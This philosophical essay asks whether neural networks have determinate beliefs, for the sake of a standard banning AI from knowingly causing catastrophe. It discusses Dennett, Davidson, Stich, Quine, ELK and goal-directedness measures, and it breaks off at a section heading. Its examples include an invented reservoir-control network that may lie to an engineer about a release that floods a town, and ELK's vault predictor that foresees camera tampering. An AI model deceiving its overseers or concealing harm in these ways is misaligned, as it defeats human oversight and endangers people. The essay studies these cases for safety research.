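# Whether There Is a Fact About What a Neural Network Knows, and What This Means for a Ban on Knowingly Causing Catastrophe

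## What a ban on knowing catastrophe asks of an AI system

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. One requirement proposed in the field, called here the never-knowingly-catastrophic standard, is that an AI system never take an action it knows will be catastrophic. The standard presupposes that there are facts about what a neural network (the kind of program behind nearly all current AI) knows. Philosophers disagree about whether there always are. Some hold that a system has whatever beliefs we would attribute to it to best predict its behaviour, an idea close to what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Others look for states inside the system that carry the beliefs.

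The demand that certain failures never happen goes back at least to Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, addresses how to get a model to report what it knows.

### Why the ban stops at what the system knows

Engineers usually train a machine-learning system to do well on average, which is enough for many jobs. A translation program can garble one sentence in ten thousand and still be good, but a program that runs a chemical plant is not good enough if it vents the tanks once in ten thousand decisions. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish a low-stakes regime, where no single action is catastrophic, from a high-stakes regime, where the worst case matters more than the average.

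Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) instead classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe. The question of what an AI system knows arises wherever we draw the line between undesirable and catastrophic events.

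No system that acts in the world can be guaranteed never to cause a catastrophe, though that is the obvious worst-case demand. *Safe AI and moral AI* points out that every action influences many later events, some of which involve harm in expectation, so a ban on causing any harm might leave an AI with nothing it is allowed to do. Mathematical proof can't provide the guarantee either. *A list of core AI safety problems* favours formal verification but concedes that nobody will have enough information about the world to prove that an unfortunate coincidence won't lead to catastrophe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, stresses that any such proof also rests on assumptions about how the world works, which may be wrong.

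A reader's comment under *Learning with catastrophes* states the difficulty more sharply. Suppose the environment can do anything computable and a judge decides from outcomes alone whether a catastrophe has occurred. Then for any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the system does. Training therefore can't find a way of behaving that is safe in every environment, because none exists. One could limit what the environment can do, or let the judge look at the system's actions too. The commenter suspected that the second option would come down to asking whether those actions were "knowably going to cause something bad to happen". Christiano's own proposal was already similar. He wrote that a record of events should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones we have a right to expect it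 to handle.

A standard could also cover accidental catastrophes but require only that the probability of catastrophe be low. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes guaranteed bounds on that probability. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The never-knowingly-catastrophic standard keeps "never" but forbids only actions the system knows would be catastrophic.

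There is a decent reason to want that trade. Engineers have long experience of testing for accidental failures, such as those of a badly built bridge, and leaving margins for them. A system that foresees a disaster and goes ahead is harder to guard against, because it uses its competence to bring about the harm and may be able to choose a moment when the safeguards are weak. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly argues that researchers can tell a harmless system from one pretending to be harmless by noticing that there are conditions under which the system might deliberately cause a catastrophe, without working out how often a harmless system would cause one by accident.

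A ban on "knowingly" causing catastrophe is narrower than a ban on "knowably" causing one. A catastrophe is knowable if a competent system in the same position would have foreseen it, but the standard covers only what this system did foresee, so a system that was careless or never checked still passes. A system could meet this minimum standard and still be unsafe to use. The standard also assumes that the system always has an option it does not know to be catastrophic. A network in charge of a failing dam with a town below each spillway may have no such option. Christiano explicitly made a similar assumption, that some policies never lead to catastrophe no matter what nature does.

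### From knowledge to belief

On most philosophical accounts of knowledge, you know something only if it is true, you believe it, and you meet some further condition, such as having good evidence. Knowledge-first philosophers, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, reverse the usual order and explain belief in terms of knowledge.

Once a catastrophe has happened, the truth condition is met. If the system opened the gate and the town flooded as a result, it was true that opening the gate would flood the town. The further condition, which rules out lucky guesses, rarely matters for safety. If a network came to believe by a lucky guess that opening the gate would flood the town, and opened it anyway, its operators should be about as alarmed as if it had had excellent evidence. So a dispute over whether the system knew becomes a dispute over whether it believed the town would flood. Belief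 matters even more for anyone applying the standard beforehand, in time to stop the action, because no catastrophe has yet shown that the belief is true.

Belief, desire and intention are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a claim that can be true or false. The claim is the state's content, or what the state represents about the world. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why anyone who cares about safety needs to know both the attitude and the content. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system tells us very little, since the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough. A system that believes a war has broken out differs a great deal from one that has the war as a goal, and both differ from a system that merely supposes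 there is a war in order to work out what would follow. The standard is about belief, so evidence that a network represents a flood in some way does not show that the network violated it.

Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. The standard as stated sets no threshold for how high a credence must be to count as knowing. If a system puts the chance of a flood at 0.4 and opens the gate, it is not obvious that the system "knows" it will cause a flood.

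Could a neural network have states of this kind? It contains two sorts of numbers that might be relevant. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they usually stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the numbers that it computes afresh from each input on the way to an output. Chalmers matches these to an old distinction between standing beliefs and active judgements. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even when you are asleep, and a network would store a standing belief like that in its weights. A judgement that you are making now corresponds to something in the activations. That towns on flood plains flood could be in the weights, then, but the judgement that this release will flood this town depends on today's water levels, and we should expect to find it in the activations if it is anywhere. (A network might also have every premise and never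 draw the conclusion, as people sometimes do.)

When an internal state carries a content, philosophers call the state the vehicle of that content. In a book, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the story. In a network, the vehicle might be a particular pattern of activations, and the content might be that the water is rising. Chalmers allows that "belief" may be too loaded a word for such states, since it is controversial whether AI systems have minds. He suggests that talking about a system's "models" and "goals" can serve many of the same purposes without settling that controversy.

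*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a case where it is natural to say that a model "knows" something, though the word leaves much open. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an automated vault that guards a diamond. One part of the system takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to a human. Some of these sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks fine. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that in such a case the prediction model seems to "know" that the camera has been tampered with, because otherwise it could not have predicted correctly what the camera would show.

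The Alignment Research Center puts "know" in quotation marks. Its argument supports the claim that information about camera tampering affects the model's prediction. To make this precise, the center considers a model that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. If such a model predicts a diamond on the screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up somewhere in the probabilities it computes for those variables. The information would then have a fairly clear location in the model. The center expects real networks to be much messier, and philosophers dispute whether information that shapes a prediction amounts to a belief. The center could mostly set this dispute aside for its own purposes. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of its contest for solutions, restricts the problem to "straightforward" questions, where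 the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. A ban on knowingly causing catastrophe has no such restriction and applies to whatever the system does, including when it is unclear what the system knows.

### Three ways to be left without an answer

A knowledge attribution is a claim that a system knows or believes something. Such a claim might be impossible to confirm or reject for three quite different reasons, all of which can also apply to claims about people.

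A ship sinks in a storm with everyone aboard. That morning, a clerk had left a storm warning in the captain's pigeonhole. The captain either read it before she sailed or didn't, and nobody alive can say which, so we can't tell whether she knew about the storm. This is an example of underdetermination, where the available evidence doesn't settle a question, though the question may have an answer.

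Suppose a landlord's boiler leaks carbon monoxide. He would know about the leak if an engineer had written to tell him, and he wouldn't if nobody had ever mentioned the boiler. In fact, one tenant has complained of headaches, another has said that the flame looks yellow, and the landlord thinks it slightly more likely than not that something is wrong. Even with a complete record of his thoughts, including how confident he was in each, you might be unable to say whether he knew, because "know" is vague. It has clear cases on both sides and borderline cases between them, though on some theories of vagueness the word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate.

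In the last case, a man finds a lump in his neck. He tells his family that it is nothing, seems to mean it, and books a holiday for next summer. He also cancels two doctor's appointments and rewrites his will. Perhaps he believes that he is ill and badly wants not to hear it. Or perhaps he believes that he is well, dislikes clinics, and is at an age when people update their wills. Suppose that both accounts fit everything he has done and everything he would do in any other circumstances, and that nothing in his brain favours one over the other. Then whether he believed he was ill is indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles it and no amount of evidence could. This is a lot to suppose, and many philosophers doubt that any real person fits the description, because they expect facts about his brain to favour one account.

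The landlord's case sits partway along a scale, and a court could pick a point on that scale without getting any fact wrong. The case of the man with the lump is different because it has two complete and incompatible stories with no scale between them. Better records would have answered the question about the captain, but by hypothesis no record would answer the question about this man.

Researchers who study neural networks don't always say whether they mean that a network's beliefs are hard to discover or that there is no fact about them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask how anyone could identify clear examples of an AI system strategically deceiving people. They argue that labeling an example requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and that making such claims about current language models is difficult at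 best and possibly underdetermined at worst. "Difficult" suggests that there is an answer but it is hard to find, while "underdetermined" could mean either that the answer is even harder to find or that there isn't one.

### An invented case: the reservoir

In an invented case, a neural network runs a reservoir above a small town. It reads the water gauges and weather forecasts, controls the floodgate, and sends instructions to the plant's crew. At two o'clock one afternoon, it instructs the crew to move the plant's pumps and trucks off the flood plain to higher ground. Shortly before three, the engineer on duty asks whether the planned release of water is safe, and the network answers that it is. At three it opens the gate. By evening the town is under water. The gate could have stayed shut for days without endangering anyone.

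The plant also records the network's activations. Afterwards, investigators run a probe on the activations from the moment the gate opened. A probe is a classifier trained to read a piece of information off a network's activations, and from these it reads "the town will flood".

The evidence conflicts on whether the network knew the release was dangerous. Its answer to the engineer suggests that it believed the release was safe, unless the answer was a lie or a stock reassurance that had little to do with the gauges. Moving the equipment suggests the opposite belief, but this might have been a routine that training had attached to high water, carried out with no thought of the town. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have meant to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it outside.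 They suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Investigators could similarly show the network high water on a day with no release planned and see whether it still orders the trucks uphill.

Even the probe, which looks like the most direct evidence, leaves open what the network represents and whether the network believes it. The pattern the probe picks up might represent that the town will flood, or only that the river will be high at the town bridge, which usually goes with flooding. Even if the pattern does represent a flood, the network might have supposed one only to check the town's defences, and then concluded that they would hold.

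So the network may have had a definite belief that the investigators haven't found yet. It may have had a middling credence in a flood, high enough to move some trucks but too low to comfortably call knowledge. Or it may be like the man with the lump, in that two different sets of beliefs and goals explain everything it did equally well, and nothing inside it determines which set it has.

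## Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. The investigators at the reservoir looked for a belief inside the network, but on this view they should look at everything the network does and would do in other circumstances. The probe might help them guess whether the network had the belief, but the answer would depend on the behaviour.

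### Three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you work out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this on a small scale when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and you then have to return to the physical stance.

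The intentional stance is useful when even a thing's design is too complicated to follow. You treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. You then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. People play against chess computers this way. For example, they expect the computer to leave a knight alone if it would lose a rook by taking it.

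Dennett's rule for working out which beliefs a system ought to have is to attribute to it all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The rule gives people slightly too many beliefs, since they forget things. It doesn't cover false beliefs, which need a separate explanation. For example, a man may believe that there is a snake on the bar stool because he seems to see one there. For desires, Dennett starts with a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Nobody has such a list for a neural network, so an interpreter would probably start from what its designers trained it to do.

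The rule makes it hard to plead ignorance. Dennett remarks that we are very sceptical of someone who says he didn't know a gun was loaded when he had stood by, awake and sighted, while it was being loaded. The reservoir network received the gauge readings and forecasts, so the rule attributes to it the belief that the water would cover the flood plain.

It is less clear whether the rule also gives the network a belief about the town, because the rule covers only truths that matter to the system. Dennett says he doesn't normally learn the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers in a room, though he could easily count them. If the network's goals concern only pumps and trucks, it might likewise have no belief about the town's fate. This would be a problem for a ban on knowingly causing catastrophe, because not caring about people would become an excuse for harming them. In this case,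 the engineer's question about safety arguably made the town relevant. An interpreter can also check whether a system keeps track of something it seems not to care about, for instance by asking it which streets will flood first.

### All there is to believing

So far this is only advice about prediction, and someone could follow it while thinking that real beliefs are something else. Dennett goes further and claims that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Such a system believes a claim if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief.

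On this view, beliefs don't depend on any particular internal machinery. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in the early 1980s) recounts Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally produces the same outputs as Ruth from the same inputs but computes them quite differently. Attributing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well, so from the intentional stance all three believe the same things.

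Dennett argues that belief does not depend on who is watching, because although we can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, how well it works is a matter of fact. He considers an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians that could predict every human movement by tracking particles. They wouldn't need to treat us as having beliefs, so perhaps we would have none from their point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond in the same way. A Martian who predicts only the actual movements misses the fact that the others would have had the same effect.

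### Davidson and Lewis on radical interpretation

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he asked how we could understand a speaker whose language we don't know at all. We can observe which sentences she accepts as true, and in what circumstances, but we have to work out her beliefs and her meanings together. If she accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence might mean that it is raining, or it might mean that the sky is clear, in which case she is wrong every time. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which we interpret her as mostly consistent and mostly right by our own standards. He later argued that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn.

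David Lewis used the same title in 1974 but started from different evidence. He supposed that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those inside his skull, and asked what Karl believes, desires and means. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone would find them out in practice. Under his principle of charity, we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have given his life so far, including mistaken beliefs where his evidence would have misled us too.

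The difference affects how investigators can use the recorded activations in the reservoir case. For Davidson, the activations can help them predict what the network would do, but are not a further source of facts about what it believes. For Lewis, they are among the facts that any interpretation has to fit. If two networks have the same history and surroundings and would behave alike in every situation, they must have the same beliefs on Davidson's approach. Lewis can allow their beliefs to differ, as he might want to if one of them merely looked up its answers in an enormous table. Dennett sides with Davidson in *Real Patterns* (1991), which places the pattern of belief in observable behaviour.

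### When a pattern is real

Interpretationists need a way to rule out bad interpretations, because it is easy to find one that fits an object's behaviour. Dennett's example is the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then keep still, as this one does. Dennett rules out this interpretation because it lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict already. *Real Patterns* develops this thought into a test.

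Dennett considers a set of pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program fills each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which gives five black bars. It also adds noise by making some dots the wrong colour. Someone could send such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits because each dot is either black or white, or by stating the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions. Dennett borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that data are random if no description of them is shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

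Dennett gives no lengths for his descriptions, but we can work some out by assuming that the rule takes 50 bits to state. Suppose the noise flips each dot with probability $p$. The best code for the exceptions then needs, on average, this many bits per dot:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This quantity is the binary entropy of the noise. It is zero when there is no noise and reaches one bit at 50%, where knowing the rule tells you nothing about any dot. For a whole picture, the lengths in bits are:

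| Noise | Rule | Exceptions | Total | Shorter than 900? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 73 | 123 | Yes |
| 25% | 50 | 730 | 780 | Yes |
| 50% | 50 | 900 | 950 | No |

The bars are a real pattern at 1% and 25% noise but not at 50%. With a rule of this length, the cutoff is about 36%. One of Dennett's pictures has so much noise that no bars are visible, and he has to ask readers to take his word that the same program made it. He denies that the bars are there but impossible to see. If mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description, there is no pattern, even though the program was printing bars. By the same reasoning, a designer doesn't give a network a belief just by intending it to have one.

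The test also rules out giving each picture a name and sending only the name. A system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots needs names of up to 900 bits, so it saves nothing.

Dennett connects patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three goes on, and every other cell goes off. Someone could build a working computer out of cells that follow these rules, and that computer could play chess. One estimate for a self-reproducing machine that contains such a computer is about ten trillion cells. You could predict the chess computer's next move by applying the rules to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or you could look at the chess position and ask what a good player would do. The second method will sometimes be wrong, but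 it takes far less work.

In the reservoir case, one afternoon's behaviour can establish little under this test. Suppose the network makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each of which takes one bit to list, and that a set of beliefs and goals takes 50 bits to state. If this interpretation is wrong about 1% of the decisions, it saves about 0.92 bits per decision and gives a shorter description than the list after 55 decisions. If it is wrong about a quarter of them, it needs 265. Opening the gate is a single decision, so the support for an interpretation has to come mostly from other days, or from simulations of them. The interpretation will also have exceptions. Opening the gate could be one of them, and two good interpretations might differ on whether it is.

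### A measure of goals that leaves out beliefs

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The main example MacDermott and colleagues use is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. They express the hypothesis that it wants the cheese with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They allow for an imperfect mouse by comparing it with a range of imaginary mice that pursue the cheese with different degrees of success. These mice are otherwise as random as possible, so that the model includes few assumptions beyond the goal. In situation $s$,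 an imaginary mouse makes move $d$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])$, where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the expected utility of that move. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it goes to the cheese more reliably.

MEG uses whichever imaginary mouse best predicts the real one. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options, the definition comes to

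$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the real mouse's behaviour and $\pi_\beta$ is the imaginary mouse's. For a series of decisions you add up the terms. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the most possible with two options.

These figures use natural logarithms. In bits, the first mouse scores about 0.28 per move, so listing a hundred of its moves would take 100 bits, but only about 72 if the reader already knew how reliably it goes for the cheese. MEG is in effect Dennett's test applied to choices, except that it doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal. A lectern that can only stay where it is scores zero, because with one option there is nothing to predict.

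Leaving out that penalty creates a difficulty, since any fixed behaviour perfectly serves some made-up goal, such as behaving in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over chosen outcomes, like whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaving out the system's own actions. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

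MEG's larger gap, for the question of what a network knows, is that it has no term for belief. The formula calculates expected utility from the true probabilities given what the mouse observes, so it can't represent the mouse being mistaken. A mouse that runs away from the cheese every time might dislike cheese, or it might want the cheese and have left and right confused. MEG gives it 0.69 either way, because a system that reliably gets the worst outcome for a utility function scores as highly as one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on such scores, but this still wouldn't separate the mouse that dislikes cheese from the mouse with a false belief. Someone who wants to know whether a network flooded a town knowingly needs to make this distinction. A measure that could help would have to vary what the system believes as well as what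 it wants.

### Beliefs in language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider what interpretationists should say about large language models. On their account, interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to work out. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but we have no independent way to tell when the apple will want to fall. By contrast, the hypothesis that a friend wants coffee predicts that she will stop wanting it after several cups and may want it again tomorrow.

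Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It might answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. We could explain this answer by the model's training text and the weights it learned, but working out the answer that way would take far too much work. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and that it has some general beliefs about such people, and this predicts most of what the model writes.

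Made-up facts don't automatically count against this explanation. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it may help us predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it gives wildly inconsistent answers to further questions about Lu, attributing the belief to it helps us predict little. Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists would deny that a model had any beliefs if it were this inconsistent about everything.

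For their other argument, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and recount their life. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, and who is plausibly Robespierre. If nobody in the training text had called Robespierre that, the model can't have copied this use of the name. On a standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. So either the model had such an intention, or we need a different theory of names, or the name refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence that language models have beliefs and intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationists give those words. They have some sympathy for the view that the name refers to nobody, so the evidence is fairly weak.

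People who think that belief requires consciousness, or a particular kind of inner state, can accept all these points about prediction without accepting that the model believes anything. They can instead use the term "quasi-belief", which Chalmers stipulates. A system has a quasi-belief that Lu is a professor if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes Lu is a professor. Interpretationists and their opponents can still disagree about whether quasi-beliefs are also beliefs.

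### The thermostat objection

A thermostat turns the boiler off when the room is warm enough. We can predict this by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is now that warm. If having beliefs is only a matter of being predictable in this way, thermostats have them, and many people take this to show that the view is wrong. MEG doesn't exclude thermostats either. A thermostat that always makes the one right choice between on and off scores 0.69 for each decision, the same as the perfect mouse.

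Dennett accepts the conclusion but argues that it amounts to very little. He would grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but points out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and switch. So it can believe at most that something is too much one way or the other.

Suppose we give a thermostat a camera that detects when people are shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same mechanism could do. Eventually we can think of only one setting in which it would work, and Dennett says it then has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He thinks there is no particular step at which real representation begins.

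This gives a sensible answer about floodgates. A simple float that opened the gate whenever the water reached a certain mark could flood the same town. But the same float could just as well empty a cistern, and nothing in it would be about a town, so it couldn't flood the town knowingly. The network that reads forecasts, directs a crew and answers an engineer's questions is much further along Dennett's scale, though he gives no rule for how far along a system must be before it can have beliefs about people drowning.

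Lederman and Mahowald's criteria suggest another reply, that thermostats have no beliefs because a mechanical explanation of them is just as easy to use and more accurate. They say something similar about ELIZA, an early chatbot that can fool people into attributing thoughts to it, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. This reply denies that thermostats have any beliefs, but it makes a system's beliefs depend on what other explanations of it exist. If researchers found a simple and accurate mechanical account of a language model, the model might turn out never to have had beliefs, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect this to happen, since they think detailed accounts of these models will be about as unwieldy as neuroscientific explanations of human behaviour. Dennett's reply seems safer because it doesn't rely on that expectation.

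### Stich's objection from irrationality

An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and nobody is like this. Stich argues that if a person's beliefs are the ones an ideally rational agent would have, we can no longer describe ordinary mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

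Another of his examples, similar to the reservoir one, concerns Oscar, an engineer who has to stop any factory operation that might cause an explosion. One day there is an explosion, and three years later a board of inquiry asks why he didn't prevent it. His data logically entailed an equation that every competent safety engineer knew meant danger. But nobody could have seen that the data entailed it until six months after the accident, when a Cambridge professor proved the necessary theorem. Oscar didn't know of the danger, although he would have if he had been ideally rational, because he would then have believed the equation. If we interpreted AI systems as ideally rational, a ban on knowingly causing catastrophe would become a ban on causing any catastrophe that could be deduced from the system's data, however difficult the deduction.

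Dennett replies that the interpreter only starts by assuming perfect rationality, then revises downward "as circumstances dictate". Stich quotes him conceding that everyone also relies on what they have learned about how people actually think, though Dennett insists that this knowledge is added to a framework of rational norms. Stich prefers this position to Dennett's harder line, on which lapses in rationality take us outside the intentional stance altogether, but he doubts that the norms contribute anything to interpretation. He thinks we don't really know what it means to ask, for example, whether a frog should believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there. In his view, we interpret others by comparing them with ourselves. We say that someone believes a claim when she is in a state similar to one that would lead us to assert it. This makes it easy to describe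 familiar mistakes, but hard to interpret people at all when their thinking is very unlike ours.

Dennett's reply succeeds in the case of Oscar. Oscar let the operation go ahead and did not want to be blown up, so an interpretation on which he never drew the conclusion predicts his behaviour better than one on which he did. Choosing the most predictive interpretation therefore already leads us to depart from the assumption of ideal rationality. The compression test also limits how far we can depart from it, because each allowance for bad reasoning makes the description longer, and an interpretation made up mostly of allowances is no shorter than a list of what the system did.

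Stich has another argument, which may apply more strongly to networks than to people. Dennett relies on evolution having made people roughly rational, but Stich points out that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may be safer as a result. Training could have the same effect. If the reservoir's operators penalised the network for every missed flood but never for false alarms, the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour might be that it expects floods that rarely come.

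Neither starting point works well for a neural network, because we can't assume that it is rational, and its mistakes may be so unlike ours that comparing it with ourselves doesn't help. Unlike Oscar's board of inquiry, an interpreter can run the network thousands of times on different inputs and learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. But she still has to decide which strange actions come from mistakes and which come from strange goals, and the same record may allow more than one answer.

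## When two sets of beliefs predict equally well

Even a complete record of what a system does may fit more than one set of beliefs. The best-known argument of this kind is about language and comes from W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". She could translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. To choose between them, she might point to the animal's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words she takes to mean "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes would fit both translations. Quine held that such rival translations always exist and that no fact makes one of them correct, a thesis he called the indeterminacy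 of translation.

Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory is underdetermined by its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains Quine's reply that translation is also indeterminate. Two translators who accept the same complete theory of the physical world, and so agree on every physical fact, could still translate the same speaker differently. But Quine's claim depends on his view that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about what speakers are disposed to say and do. If facts about a speaker's brain also matter, they might favour one translation even when all her behaviour fits both.

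### Brown, Jones and Ella

Davidson accepted that rival interpretations can be equally good, but he thought this was harmless. In a passage that Dennett quotes in *Real Patterns*, Davidson compares them to temperature scales. The air can be both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and having two scales doesn't make temperature any less real.

In an example of Davidson's, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker calls emeralds blue. We can interpret her as meaning green by "blue" and being right, or as meaning blue and having a false belief about emeralds. Davidson thought that nothing in the world makes one interpretation the correct one, and that we can use either if we stick to it, just as we can use Celsius or Fahrenheit. But unlike the two temperature scales, the two interpretations differ on whether she knows what colour emeralds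 are.

Dennett calls the analogy flawed. Converting a temperature from one scale to the other never leads anyone to expect different weather, but he thinks two equally good interpretations can lead to different predictions. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do next. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires, though not on every point. Often they make the same bet and win, and when they both lose, they attribute the loss to noise. Sometimes they bet differently, as when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Brown wins some of these bets and Jones wins others, and there may be no pattern in the wins that either could use to improve his interpretation.

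Suppose she does. Dennett denies that this shows Brown had the better interpretation. Brown had wrongly predicted things like whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster, and had dismissed these mistakes as noise. Dennett argues that Jones is no less principled if he dismisses his own mistake in the same way. Dennett grants that a close look at Ella in her last moments would have favoured Brown, since the decision must have been under way in her brain before she acted. But he says that looking so closely means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both men had agreed to ignore such detail because it made prediction easier.

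He doesn't think every interpretation can survive this way. Someone who insists that a person didn't believe a gun was loaded may have to add that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, then explain why she would think that, and so on. But he thinks two interpretations could both be compact and reliable over the long run and still disagree on crucial cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. In 2018, he wrote that there can always be "a tie for first".

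Dennett's argument works only if the mistakes have no pattern. If Jones were wrong mainly on days when Ella was desperate, he could correct his interpretation, and the two interpretations would no longer predict equally well. Dennett gives no real case where two interpretations keep predicting equally well, and a neural network is less likely to be one than Ella is, because interpreters can rerun it and look for a pattern in their mistakes.

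Still, the example is a problem for a ban on knowingly causing catastrophe, because the ban applies to rare decisions and the compression test gives them no more weight than ordinary ones. Stating which one of 1,000 predictions failed takes about ten bits, whether the prediction was about a lobster or a suicide. An interpretation that gets the flood right but takes ten more bits to state is therefore no better by this test than one that gets it wrong. Safety engineers could give catastrophes more weight, and Dennett allows people to choose between patterns on practical grounds. The engineers would then have a sensible reason to use one interpretation, but on Dennett's view they would not have discovered what the network had believed.

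### How much indeterminacy to expect

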